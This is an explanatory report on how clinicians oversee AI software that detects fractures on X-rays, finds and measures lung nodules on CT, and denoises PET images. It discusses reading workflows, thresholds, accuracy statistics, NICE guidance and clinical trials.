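# Human oversight of AI tools for fracture detection, lung nodule detection and PET noise removal

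## The three tools and the clinician's report

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software at several points between the scanner and the written report. Some tools check X-rays for broken bones. Others look for lung nodules on CT (computed tomography) scans, which are cross-sections of the body built from many X-ray measurements. Nodules are small spots in the lung that are usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. A third kind of tool reduces noise in PET (positron emission tomography) images, which show where a radioactive tracer has collected in the body.

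In all three cases, a qualified clinician still signs the final read, which is the interpretation that enters the patient's record as the report. The fracture and nodule tools are computer-aided detection (CADe), which marks places on an image where an abnormality may be. They are also decision support, meaning that a clinician considers their output before making the decision. PET denoising happens before the clinician reads the image. It estimates what the image would look like with less random noise, and the clinician reads that estimate.

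### Three scans, from the machine to the signature

NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on treatments and technology, sets out the usual route for someone who goes to an urgent care centre after falling on an outstretched hand. A nurse, an advanced practitioner or a doctor examines the wrist and requests an X-ray. A diagnostic radiographer takes the X-ray and may add a preliminary comment. The image goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores images for viewing on the hospital's screens. The urgent care clinician then looks at the image and decides whether the patient gets a cast, is referred or goes home.

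Ideally, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading images) or a trained reporting radiographer gives the definitive report before the patient leaves. Clinical experts told NICE that this is not always possible and that the report can take days to weeks, so treatment can start well before it arrives. The fracture software works on the image in PACS and marks where it found a possible break. It helps the urgent care clinician most, because they have to act during the visit. The radiologist who signs the report may see the same mark the following week, after a patient with a missed fracture has been using an injured wrist for days.

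A chest CT involves fewer people and many more images. The radiographer runs the scanner, a computer reconstructs a few hundred slices, and a radiologist scrolls through them looking for spots that may be a few millimetres across. Nodule software marks possible nodules and measures them, and the measurements matter as much as the marks. Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, point out that most guidelines base the next step on a nodule's diameter or volume, and that manual measurements vary substantially, both between radiologists and when the same radiologist repeats them. In the Dutch–Belgian NELSON screening trial, 9.2% of scans fell into an intermediate range, and all of those people needed another CT three months later. The radiologist accepts, corrects or ignores the marks and signs the report, and the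 doctor who ordered the scan acts on it.

(Real screens are messier. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT that software has flagged for a nodule. One tool has written its findings into PACS, another has posted a risk score in a worklist of its own, and yet another needs a separate login.)

For a PET scan, a technologist injects the patient with a tracer, most often a radioactive form of glucose that many tumours take up faster than normal tissue. The patient rests for about an hour and then lies in the scanner, which records the radiation coming out of the body. Detections are random, so when a small dose or a short scan yields few of them, the image is grainy, like a photograph taken in poor light. A computer reconstructs the image and the denoiser smooths it. A nuclear medicine physician, or a radiologist with the right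 training, reads the denoised image next to a CT from the same session. Before signing the report, the physician also measures the standardised uptake value (SUV), the tracer concentration in a piece of tissue adjusted for injected activity and body weight.

### How the software learns

Geppert and colleagues note that earlier detection software relied on predefined rules, thresholds and patterns. Current programs use neural networks, which learn the relevant patterns from examples.

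A neural network for fracture detection is a long calculation, arranged in layers, that turns the pixel values of an X-ray into a score, say between 0 (no fracture) and 1 (fracture). The calculation contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They start out random, so the first scores are useless. Developers then feed in an X-ray that experts have labelled. Suppose the label is "fracture" and the score is 0.3. An algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have brought the score closer to 1, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After many passes over many thousands of images, the weights settle at values that give high scores to X-rays that show fractures. The developers then fix the weights and test the network on images they had kept out of training.

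The network learns what counts as a fracture only from the experts' labels, so if the experts overlooked a certain kind of break, the network will tend to miss it too. Peng (2025) notes in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models* that few imaging datasets contain expert classifications fit for training or testing. The maker also has to choose the minimum score at which the tool marks a suspected fracture. Lowering this threshold catches more fractures but raises more false alarms.

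The score typically comes without reasons. Radiologists told Knowable Magazine that this makes the software hard to overrule. A doctor can use medical knowledge to judge a drug-interaction warning, but when the software marks what looks like normal lung, a radiologist has to wonder whether it has detected something people can't see.

A denoiser can learn in the same way, except that the label is another image. Developers take a full-length PET scan, discard most of the recorded events to imitate a short scan, and train the network to turn the short-scan image into the full-length one. The network learns to produce images that look the way full-length scans usually do. Where there are too few events to show whether a small hot spot is present, it still has to assign values to those pixels.

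### A mark on the image, or a new image

Fracture detection software draws a box on a wrist X-ray without changing the pixels underneath. The clinician can switch the box off and look at the bone, where the evidence against a wrong mark is still visible. If the software misses a fracture, nothing prompts the clinician to look, which is a real weakness, but the fracture is still in the image and a careful reader can find it.

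None of this holds for a denoised PET image, because the physician's skill is in reading the image and the error arises when the image is produced. If the network has smoothed away a faint lesion, the image shows ordinary tissue there, and looking harder will not reveal the lesion. The network may also produce a hallucination, which in imaging means a realistic-looking feature that software has added to the image and that is not in the patient. It looks like tracer uptake because training rewarded that resemblance.

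So the physician needs something else to compare the denoised image with. The obvious choice is the version without denoising, if the department has kept it and sends it to the reading screen. This helps only somewhat, because that version is grainy and noise can look like a faint spot. The physician can also use the CT from the same session or another scan.

The distinction between marking an image and changing it is not always clear. Every PET image is already the result of a calculation, and ordinary smoothing filters also wash out small lesions. A physicist can work out in advance how much a fixed filter blurs, whereas a network's effect varies with what is in the image. Some lung software alters images too. In a study by Singh and colleagues that Geppert and colleagues review, two radiologists read CT scans first unaltered and then with the blood vessels suppressed to make nodules stand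 out. The radiologists could safely rely on the altered scan because they had already seen the original.

Most authorised AI devices only analyse data. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, cites a taxonomy in *npj Digital Medicine* that sorted 736 devices by function. Of these, 84 (11.4%) enhance images, which includes removing noise.

### When the clinician sees the output

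The same nodule detection software can run before, during or after the radiologist's reading. The timing determines how much of that reading is independent of the software.

When the software is a second reader, the clinician first reads the scan without it and then reviews its marks. Another study in Geppert and colleagues' review, by Hsu and colleagues in Taiwan, used this arrangement. Three trainees and three experienced chest radiologists read 150 CT scans unaided, then read them again with the software's analysis.

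When the tool is a concurrent reader, its marks are visible from the start. Radiologists at 14 institutions in the Korean Lung Cancer Screening Project worked this way in ordinary practice. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, reports several studies in which concurrent reading took less time than second reading and performed only minimally worse. But nobody reads the scan without the marks first, which makes automation bias possible. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own reading or other evidence is reason to reject it.

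Software used as a first reader examines the scan before any clinician, and its result determines what the clinician then looks at. In lung screening, according to *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening*, the radiologist would review only the nodules that the software had rated clinically significant. This saves the most work but needs the most accurate software, since nobody looks for what the software left out. As of 2023, according to the European guide, no such system was licensed for clinical use. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, includes an example from breast screening. In a 2022 "decision-referral" study, Leibig and colleagues used past mammograms from eight German screening units to test what would happen if software read the examinations first and referred the uncertain ones to a radiologist.

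Triage software reorders the worklist so that scans that look urgent are read sooner. A human still reads every scan, and if the tool misses something, the scan waits its normal turn. In January 2026 Aidoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared such a tool for abdominal CT, which IntuitionLabs describes as covering 14 conditions in one workflow. The breast screening review uses "AI-led triage" more broadly, for software that determines how many humans, if any, read an examination, so some examinations may get no human reading.

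In that last case, called autonomous reading, software reports some images and no clinician looks at them. The long-standing example is from outside radiology. LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018, analyses images of the eye in a primary care office and gives a result for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. In radiology, Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for autonomous reports on normal breast screening examinations.

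A hospital can't choose freely among these options. Each device has an intended use, which is the maker's legally binding statement of what it is for and who may use it. If the maker tested a tool as a second reader, a staff shortage doesn't justify using it as a first reader.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real abnormalities, or of patients who have one, that a reader (human or machine) finds. Specificity is the share of patients without the abnormality whom the reader correctly calls negative. Both describe the reader, but a clinician looking at a mark wants to know how likely the mark is to be right. The positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are true, measures this.

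Suppose 1,000 patients have an X-ray, 200 of them have a fracture, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks a fracture | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Software marks nothing | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 180 out of 260, or 69%. Even with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about three in ten of the patients the software marks have no fracture. Of the 740 patients it leaves unmarked, 20 do have a fracture.

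Geppert and colleagues assume that 0.5% of people who attend lung screening have cancer. Among 10,000 such people, a tool with the same 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would mark 45 of the 50 who have cancer and 995 of the 9,950 who don't. Its positive predictive value would drop to about 4% because a much larger share of the people scanned don't have the disease. Somebody has to look at all 1,040 marked scans, and Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down for this reason.

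Published accuracy figures depend on how a study counts errors and what it treats as the correct answer. Studies may count patients or individual nodules, so three false marks in one healthy person can count as one error or three. The correct answer is often another radiologist's opinion. In NICE's assessment of fracture software, it is the report of a consultant radiologist or reporting radiographer, so a fracture that the software found and the specialist missed would count as a false alarm.

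The accuracy of software alone also differs from that of a clinician using it. Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which software detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90%. The radiologists would still find some of the 5% that the software missed. If their misses were independent of the software's, the two together would miss one nodule in 200. This assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct mark the software makes, and their false alarms would also add up.

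### How many of these tools exist

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices that it has authorised for sale in the United States. It last updated the list on 4 September 2026, according to its log of device news, *CDRH New* (2026). In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the list that month, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. IntuitionLabs gives the same total and dates the most recent decision to 29 June.

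Press coverage in August 2026 gave a lower figure of about 1,400 AI devices, three quarters of them for radiology. The figure comes from Knowable Magazine, which dated it to early 2026. It was correct then, as MedTech Dive found more than 1,400 devices on the FDA's list after the 4 March update. The FDA updated the list again in June and September.

The 1,230 entries are devices reviewed by the FDA's radiology panel, and they include ultrasound machines and MRI scanners with built-in AI as well as programs that read scans. New versions of old products also get their own entries. The *npj Digital Medicine* taxonomy reduced 1,016 authorisations to 736 distinct devices. The list may also omit some AI devices, because the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the list is not comprehensive.

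Being on the list is also weak evidence that a device helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the published literature for every AI device cleared up to 5 December 2025, and found three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

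## Fracture detection on X-rays

A wrist examination normally includes at least two views, one from the front and one from the side, because a break that is hard to see from one angle can be obvious from another. The fracture software copies the images once they reach PACS. Its network finds regions in each view that might contain a break and scores them. The software discards regions that score below the manufacturer's threshold and draws a box around the rest. It also gives a result for the whole examination, usually based on the highest-scoring region, so one suspicious spot on the side view is enough to label the wrist "fracture". The marked copy then appears in PACS beside the original.

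Products differ slightly in what they display. According to the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics*, BoneView, from the French company Gleamer, shows a fracture probability for the examination and an overlay on the suspicious region. RBfracture, from Radiobotics in Copenhagen, gives an alert and a location. Its developers trained it on about 320,000 X-rays.

All this takes time, which is short in urgent care. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of 6 to 23 minutes between the X-ray and the software's result at a Danish hospital. A doctor who opens the image straight away may have decided on treatment before the result arrives.

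### Where to set the threshold

Take the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 200 of them with a fracture, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose its threshold is 0.5. Moving the threshold might change the results like this (the numbers are invented, but every detector shows the pattern):

| Threshold | Fractures missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 160 |
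| 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 16 |

At a setting of 0.3, the software misses very few fractures, but nearly half of its marks are wrong. At 0.8, its marks are almost always right, but 40 people with a broken bone get no mark. The maker has to build a better network to lower the numbers in both columns at once. A single setting also may not suit every body part. A Rotterdam-led team found that RBfracture's accuracy was consistent across three university hospitals, but thought the software might still need adjusting by body part, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection*.

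Some makers use two thresholds and label results between them "doubt". With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the tool in the table would label 176 patients "fracture", 646 "none" and 178 "doubt". Reporting doubt is honest and useful to clinicians, but it can make published accuracy look better than it is. If a study excludes the doubtful patients, the tool has found 160 of 166 fractures (96%) and correctly labelled 640 of 656 patients without one (98%). No single threshold in the table comes close to that on both measures.

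*Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, a *Skeletal Radiology* study that drew attention in November 2026, tested Milvue's SmartUrgences software without a clinician and reported a sensitivity of 97.4%. Yesil (2026), in *AI Catches 97 Percent of Emergency Hip Fractures*, reports that the study included 539 consecutive emergency patients aged 60 or over at two hospital centres and used expert consensus as the correct answer. The software returned "doubt" for 52 of them, and the main analysis left those patients out.

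Among the other 487 patients, the percentages imply that the tool found 186 fractures, missed 5 and raised 40 false alarms. It reported "none" for 261 patients, about one in 52 of whom had a broken hip. That is a good result for a tool that assists a doctor, but it is more worrying if the "none" group would be sent home without a doctor reading their X-rays, because a missed hip fracture delays surgery and raises the risk of death. Yesil recommends that a radiologist sign off every positive result, which would deal with the 40 false alarms but not the five missed fractures, because those were reported as negative.

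### Where the software goes wrong

Some fractures leave little or no trace on an X-ray. Doctors call them occult fractures, and two well-known sites are the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, and the femoral neck, which joins the thigh bone to the ball of the hip. If the X-ray shows no trace of the fracture, the software can't find it and the patient needs CT or MRI.

Quite often, an X-ray classed as negative or indeterminate does show some trace of the fracture. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* covers a September 2026 paper in *Radiology* on a model called OccuNet. On fractures classed as negative or indeterminate on the X-ray, OccuNet had a sensitivity of 94.7%, against 86.2% for radiologists and 68.8% for emergency physicians.

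The same may not be true of every product. Clinicians most want help with subtle fractures, which are also the ones commercial tools miss most. Midfoot fractures are hard for everyone to detect. Paul Botti of Geneva University Hospitals tested BoneView on the foot and ankle X-rays of 701 emergency patients. He warned that even experienced clinicians miss fractures around the midfoot joints (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI comparable to radiologists in detecting foot fractures*, 2026).

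Software that analyses only the current image can mistake an old fracture for a new one, because a healed bone may keep a bump, a bend or a faint line. Clinicians have better evidence because they can ask about earlier injuries and press on the spot to see whether it hurts.

Children's bones grow from plates of cartilage near their ends. Cartilage barely shows on an X-ray, so a healthy growth plate appears as a dark gap across the bone, much like a fracture, and its appearance changes with age. A real fracture can also run along the plate and barely change the X-ray. Clinical experts told NICE that evidence is limited for children under two and for injuries that may result from abuse.

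Casts cause different problems. Plaster adds texture to the image that hides fine lines in the bone. The doctor also usually knows about the fracture already and wants to check whether the bone ends are still aligned, which a box marked "fracture" doesn't show.

Then there are the parts of the body, and the conditions, that a product was never meant to cover. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) sets out the scope of the four tools that it allows hospitals to use:

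| Tool (maker) | Ages | Bones | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView (Gleamer) | 2 and over | Limbs, ribs, mid and lower spine | Dislocation, fluid in a joint, bone lesion |
| Rayvolve (AZmed) | Any | Limbs, ribs | Dislocation, fluid in a joint, six chest findings |
| RBfracture (Radiobotics) | 2 and over | Limbs, ribs | Fluid in the knee or elbow, fat and blood in the knee |
| TechCare Alert (Milvue) | Any | Limbs, ribs | Dislocation, fluid in the elbow, four chest findings |

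None of the four tools covers the skull or the neck. Only BoneView lists bone lesions, which include tumours. With the other three, an X-ray that shows a tumour but no fracture can come back unmarked, and a hurried reader may assume it is normal. NICE's experts feared that staff would look less carefully for anything other than a fracture. To prevent this, the committee suggested that staff read the X-ray before seeing the software's result.

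### Why urgent care is the main setting

The urgent care clinician who treats the patient before the definitive report arrives is usually not a specialist in reading X-rays. NICE cites an estimate that clinicians miss fractures, or diagnose them late, in around 3% to 10% of cases. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* gives a lower range of 2% to 9%, and *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* gives 1% to 3.7%. The error rate rises at night, when some hospitals have no consultant radiologist available.

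Software is attractive here because it works the same at night as during the day, and non-specialists also have more to gain from it than radiologists do. In one of the studies NICE considered, BoneView raised emergency physicians' sensitivity from 61% to 74%. In another, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 92% to 95% with TechCare Alert. The studies used different products and X-rays, so their results aren't directly comparable, but radiologists who already find 92% of fractures have little room to improve.

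NICE published its guidance on 14 January 2025 as HTE20 and has since renumbered it HTG739 without changing the recommendations (NICE, 2025). The NHS may use the four tools for two years while the companies gather evidence, provided each tool has regulatory approval and has passed NHS England's assessment of digital products. The companies must report to NICE every year that this work is going ahead, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it isn't. A fifth product, qMSK from Qure.ai, may be used only in research because NICE's reviewers found no study comparing clinicians with and without it.

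Besides accuracy, NICE's evidence plan covers whether the marks change treatment, how many patients staff refer to fracture clinics, how often the software fails to produce a result, and whether clinicians using it overlook other conditions. It also covers the real costs. The committee assumed £1 per scan in its economic model, while experts estimated that connecting a tool to a hospital's systems costs between £1,200 and £120,000. The two years end in January 2027, counting from publication.

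### A safety net that may be two weeks late

NICE's committee judged the clinical risk to be low for two reasons. The software is used in addition to normal care, in which a professional looks at every image and decides on the treatment. A radiologist or reporting radiographer also still writes the definitive report, and can catch what the software and the first reader both missed.

The second reason is a good one in a hospital that reports X-rays before patients leave. Where the report takes two weeks, it's much weaker, and the committee's own discussion of costs shows why. Its experts explained that after a two-week delay, a broken wrist may have started to heal in the wrong position and need a different kind of surgery. A missed ankle fracture may need an operation as well as a brace or cast. In these cases the late report does find the fracture, but it can't give the patient back the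 simpler treatment. (It may also give them grounds for a negligence claim.)

NICE also notes that the software may bring less benefit where reports arrive before discharge. Together, the two points mean that the tools are most useful where reports take longest to arrive.

Late radiology reports don't make the tools dangerous, because reports are just as late without software. The tools' safety depends on whether they make the first decision better or worse. The worry is that a nurse who would have spotted a fracture alone will defer to software that marked nothing and send the patient home. Studies that compare clinicians with and without software count such cases, and clinicians still find more fractures overall with it. NICE's verdict is therefore reasonable on average, but where reports come late, it depends on that accuracy evidence, and the radiologist's eventual report adds little.

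Oversight also depends on what staff do when they disagree with the software. NICE requires clear local protocols for this but doesn't write them. The cautious rule would be for clinicians to treat a suspected fracture as a fracture until the report arrives, whatever the software shows.

### How good the accuracy evidence is

Farmer, Coelho and colleagues (2026) at the University of Exeter wrote the assessment behind the guidance, *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*. Their searches in mid-2024 found 16 studies of clinicians using the tools, none of which took place in the UK. Most of the readers were radiology specialists or groups of mixed experience, and few were the staff who first read X-rays in urgent care. The results varied too much to combine, and the Exeter group concluded that it could not estimate even roughly how accurate the tools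 are in their intended use.

NICE did find a general trend towards fewer missed fractures, with no increase in false alarms. Besides the rise from 61% to 74% with BoneView, it lists rises from 74% to 83% with RBfracture and from 79% to 94% with Rayvolve.

Readers' baseline sensitivity in these studies is suspiciously low. A reader with 61% sensitivity misses 39% of fractures, whereas NICE cites 3% to 10% for ordinary practice. The gap arises partly because the readers saw only the X-rays and could not examine the patient or consult their history. Researchers also often chose the cases, which can fill a study with hard ones. NICE's committee thought this could exaggerate the benefit of AI.

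BoneView helped physicians find 13 more of every 100 fractures, which was a third of those they had been missing. If it also removed a third of the misses in a clinic that overlooks 10 fractures in 100, staff would find roughly three more. In a clinic that overlooks 3 in 100, they would find about one more. These gains are much smaller than 13, but they may still be well worth £1 a scan.

None of the 16 studies reported what happened to patients, and Farmer and colleagues could not tell whether finding the extra fractures helped them. Some missed fractures cause serious harm, while others are so slight that finding them would not have changed the treatment. They also expected hospitals to keep treating high-risk suspected fractures as a precaution, so the effect on workload is unclear. In their economic model, most of the tools were worth the money, but none were under pessimistic assumptions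 about accuracy.

(Accuracy figures for one product can differ wildly. One study that fed into the model gave Rayvolve a specificity of 67% to 75%, and AZmed objected that it had tested an outdated version. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres and a customer of AZmed, announced a study of 195,706 bone and joint examinations in which the software alone reached 96.4%. SimonMed's chief medical officer was its senior author.)

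Newer reader studies more closely resemble urgent care. In *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool*, Bonde, Kjærgaard and colleagues had eight junior doctors from an emergency department read 246 hip examinations with and without the software. Seven of the eight found more fractures with it. On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 73%, so it would have flagged about one in four patients who had no hip fracture. The maker had evidently set a low threshold. In the OccuNet study, emergency physicians' sensitivity for femoral-neck fractures rose from 84.3% to 95.6% with the model's help, and radiologists' rose from 93.7% to 97.2%.

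A larger study addressed the complaint about hand-picked cases by taking patients in the order they came. It covered 500 adults with suspected limb fractures at each of three academic hospitals, in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Four clinicians per hospital, a mix of radiologists and emergency physicians, read their own hospital's cases with and without the software. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes a fracture that readers first missed, a suspected scaphoid fracture in a 29-year-old man whose bone had not shifted. However, the readers were still looking at old X-rays and were not treating patients.

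### Trials with patients in the building

*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective study at Leipzig's university hospital. It followed patients aged 2 to 18 who had limb X-rays during on-call hours from April to September 2025. The main outcome was how often the hospital had to call a child back because the first reading was corrected. The study was quasi-randomised, meaning that the method for deciding who got the software was not fully random.

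Such corrections were less frequent with the software, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Pediatric Fracture Detection and Diagnostic Revisions* (2026). Corrections that changed the treatment were rare in both groups. The software made no clear difference to how long children stayed, how often doctors consulted a senior colleague or how confident the doctors felt. It was accurate by itself, so poor detection doesn't explain the result. More likely, there were too few serious errors for a study of this size to show a reduction. Deffaa and colleagues aimed to estimate how big an effect to expect, so their study provides a first measurement and doesn't prove that the tools are useless.

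Jul and colleagues, the Danish group that timed the software, also compared how many patients had their treatment changed before, during and after the software's introduction. They found no difference, again in a small population.

Bigger trials are under way, including SAMURAI-fracture, which tests RBfracture in emergency departments and minor injury units at four UK health trusts. Under its protocol, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, each site alternates between a month with the software on and a month with it off for six months, with the starting condition chosen at random. The main outcome is "inappropriate healthcare contacts", which include needless referrals to fracture clinics and repeat visits to hospital.

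This design suits the problem because it compares each hospital with itself and measures an outcome that both patients and managers would notice. One weakness is that staff know which month they are in. Another is that what they learn from the boxes in March may still help them in April, which would make the software look less useful than it is. The trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026), lists Radiobotics as the funder and Oxford University Hospitals as the sponsor. The trial was still recruiting in February 2026.

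In Austria, Salzburg's public hospital group leads a randomised trial that aims for 4,800 participants at three sites. The trial had not finished recruiting in January 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Evaluating AI Assistance for Faster and More Accurate Detection of Bone Injuries*. NICE had also been waiting for FRACT-AI, a study of BoneView with British urgent care staff as readers, and ISRCTN (2024) now lists that study as completed. FRACT-AI uses old X-rays, so it can help assess how accurately British staff read X-rays with BoneView, but it can't show what happens to patients afterwards.

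### Using the marks to reorder the queue

Fracture software can also triage X-rays by moving those with a suspected break to the top of the radiologist's list. SimonMed (2026) announced in November that this had cut its mean reporting time for examinations showing a fracture by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours. The company analysed more than 510,000 bone and joint X-rays taken at over 200 centres, from before it introduced the software in 2022 to full use in 2025.

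Cutting the wait from two days to eight hours would matter a great deal to somebody walking on a broken ankle. But the study is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and a lot else could have changed at the company in three years. SimonMed's own results suggest that it did. Moving one X-ray up a queue pushes others down, so if the order of reading were the only change, examinations without a fracture should have waited longer, but SimonMed says that they got faster too.

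So something must have sped up the whole operation. Extra radiologists, new working hours or quicker reading with the marks on screen could have done so, and the announcement doesn't separate their effects from those of the reordering. SimonMed is also not a neutral tester, because it has used AZmed's software since 2023 and supplied the data behind AZmed's 2024 FDA clearance for children's fractures.

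### Asking a chatbot instead

A general chatbot will also answer questions about an X-ray, although its maker did not build it to detect fractures. Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on fractures of the radius near the wrist, which the journal *Emergency Radiology* published in October 2026. The researchers gave the model 396 frontal X-rays from a public Stanford collection, each in a new conversation with a single yes-or-no question. Two orthopaedic specialists had agreed on the correct answers.

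GPT-5 gave no clear answer for 26 images, which the researchers left out. In the rest, it missed 83 of the 170 fractures (a sensitivity of 51.2%) and reported a fracture in 59 of the 200 X-rays that had none (a specificity of 70.5%). This is only a little better than guessing. Someone who answered "fracture" for a random 30% of the images would raise about as many false alarms and find 30% of the fractures. In the 1,000-patient example, about 30% of GPT-5's positive answers would be right, compared with 69% of the detector's.

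For comparison, BoneView reached 92.0% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity for the same kind of fracture on frontal X-rays, in a study summarised by Consultant360. That study used different images, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is little doubt that BoneView does better. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, tested older general models and a purpose-trained network on the same children's wrist X-rays, and the general models did worse.

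The GPT-5 test was also harsh because the model lacked a side view and a patient who could point to where it hurt, both of which a doctor would have had. The researchers limit their conclusion to one version of the model and one way of asking, and newer versions may do better. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* compared chatbots with physicians on six long bones. ChatGPT-5.2 answered correctly for 76% to 94% of images, depending on the bone, while the typical emergency physician scored 90% to 98%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 68% to 84%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse on five of the six bones, at 16% to 52%.

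Claude's best result was 78%, on the ulna in the forearm, but when the researchers repeated the test later, its answers for that bone matched its earlier ones no more often than chance. By contrast, a detector with fixed weights normally gives the same X-ray the same score every time, so a hospital can at least find out which fractures it tends to miss.

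## Lung nodule detection on CT

Fracture software mainly has to find the break, but nodule software also has to measure the nodule, and a product that is good at finding nodules can be poor at measuring them. Measurement matters because a nodule's size largely determines whether the radiologist ignores it, scans the patient again in three months or a year, or arranges more tests.

### From a stack of slices to a list of nodules

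The software first works out which part of the scan is lung. Lungs are full of air and look much darker on CT than muscle or bone, so a program can trace their boundary and discard everything outside it. This is difficult where a nodule touches the chest wall, because the two are about equally bright. A boundary that is too tight excludes the nodule, while one that is too loose includes structures outside the lung. Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues (2026), in *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, ran three commercial products on routine scans from a hospital in Innsbruck. The software's false detections included a nipple, the edge of a rib and a breathing tube.

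The software then searches the lungs for possible nodules. It must search in three dimensions because a nodule and a blood vessel running straight through a slice both appear on that slice as a round bright dot. The vessel continues on the slices above and below, while the nodule ends, so the network analyses small blocks of neighbouring slices together. Thin slices help a great deal because they show each nodule more times. A 5 mm nodule appears on about five slices that are 1 mm thick, but on only one or two that are 5 mm thick.

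This search produces many false candidates, so a further step scores every candidate and removes those below the maker's threshold. *Pulmonary nodules* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that found 85.4% of the nodules in a public collection of scans, with an average of one false mark per scan. At a more sensitive setting, the network found 90.1% but averaged four false marks per scan.

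The software outlines each nodule that remains and calculates its diameter and volume. Its other outputs depend on the product. According to *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, the tools from Siemens and Coreline also give the nodule's type and lobe, and the one from Optellum gives a score for how likely the nodule is to be cancer.

If the patient has had an earlier scan, some products also match the old nodules to the new ones and calculate how fast each has grown. Patients breathe in to a different depth at each scan, so nodules shift position, and a growth figure is meaningless if the program has paired a nodule with its neighbour. In Innsbruck, the three tools produced a comparison in 76% to 85% of the cases with a follow-up scan.

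### Why small measuring errors matter

The volume V of a round nodule with diameter d is

V = π × d³ / 6

Growth is easier to see in a nodule's volume than in its diameter. When a nodule grows from 6 mm to 7.5 mm across, its diameter increases by a quarter, but its volume nearly doubles, from 113 mm³ to 221 mm³. Sakoda and Henderson (2025), in *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, point out that the NELSON screening trial used volume to assess nodules, whereas the main American trial used diameter. But using volume also magnifies measurement errors. If the software measures a 6 mm nodule as 6.5 mm, the calculated volume is 27% too large.

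Such an error can change what happens to the patient. Jöbstl and colleagues applied the British Thoracic Society's guideline, which gives this advice for solid nodules:

| Size at first scan | Advice |
|---|---|
| Under 5 mm, or under 80 mm³ | No follow-up |
| 5 to 6 mm at the longest | CT after one year |
| 80 to 300 mm³ (roughly 6 to 8 mm) | CT after three months |
| 300 mm³ or more | Calculate the cancer risk: CT after three months if it is under 10%, otherwise PET-CT |

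If one tool measures a nodule at 5.8 mm and another measures it at 6.1 mm, the patient's next scan would be in a year based on the first measurement and in three months based on the second. In Innsbruck, the three tools' average measurements did not differ significantly, yet contextflow's product put 14% of its nodules in the one-year group, compared with about 5% for MeVis's Veolity.

The tools' advice did not differ significantly under the guideline of the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists. This guideline has no separate category for nodules of 5 to 6 mm. Jöbstl and colleagues conclude that it is less affected by differences between products. That is plausible, but the guideline does not apply to patients with cancer, so they could only test it on fewer than 100 nodules per tool, which made any difference harder to detect.

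Errors matter even more when the software calculates growth. The usual measure is the volume doubling time, which is how long the nodule would take to double in volume at its current rate:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(V₂ / V₁)

Here t is the number of days between the scans, and V₁ and V₂ are the earlier and later volumes. Under the British guideline, a doubling time of up to 400 days calls for treatment, 400 to 600 days for a biopsy, and more than 600 days means that surveillance can stop. Take a nodule that measured 6 mm a year ago:

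| Diameter now | Doubling time | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 mm | 674 days | Stop surveillance |
| 7.2 mm | 463 days | Biopsy |
| 7.5 mm | 378 days | Treatment |

The difference between stopping and treating is 0.7 mm, about the width of one pixel on a chest CT.

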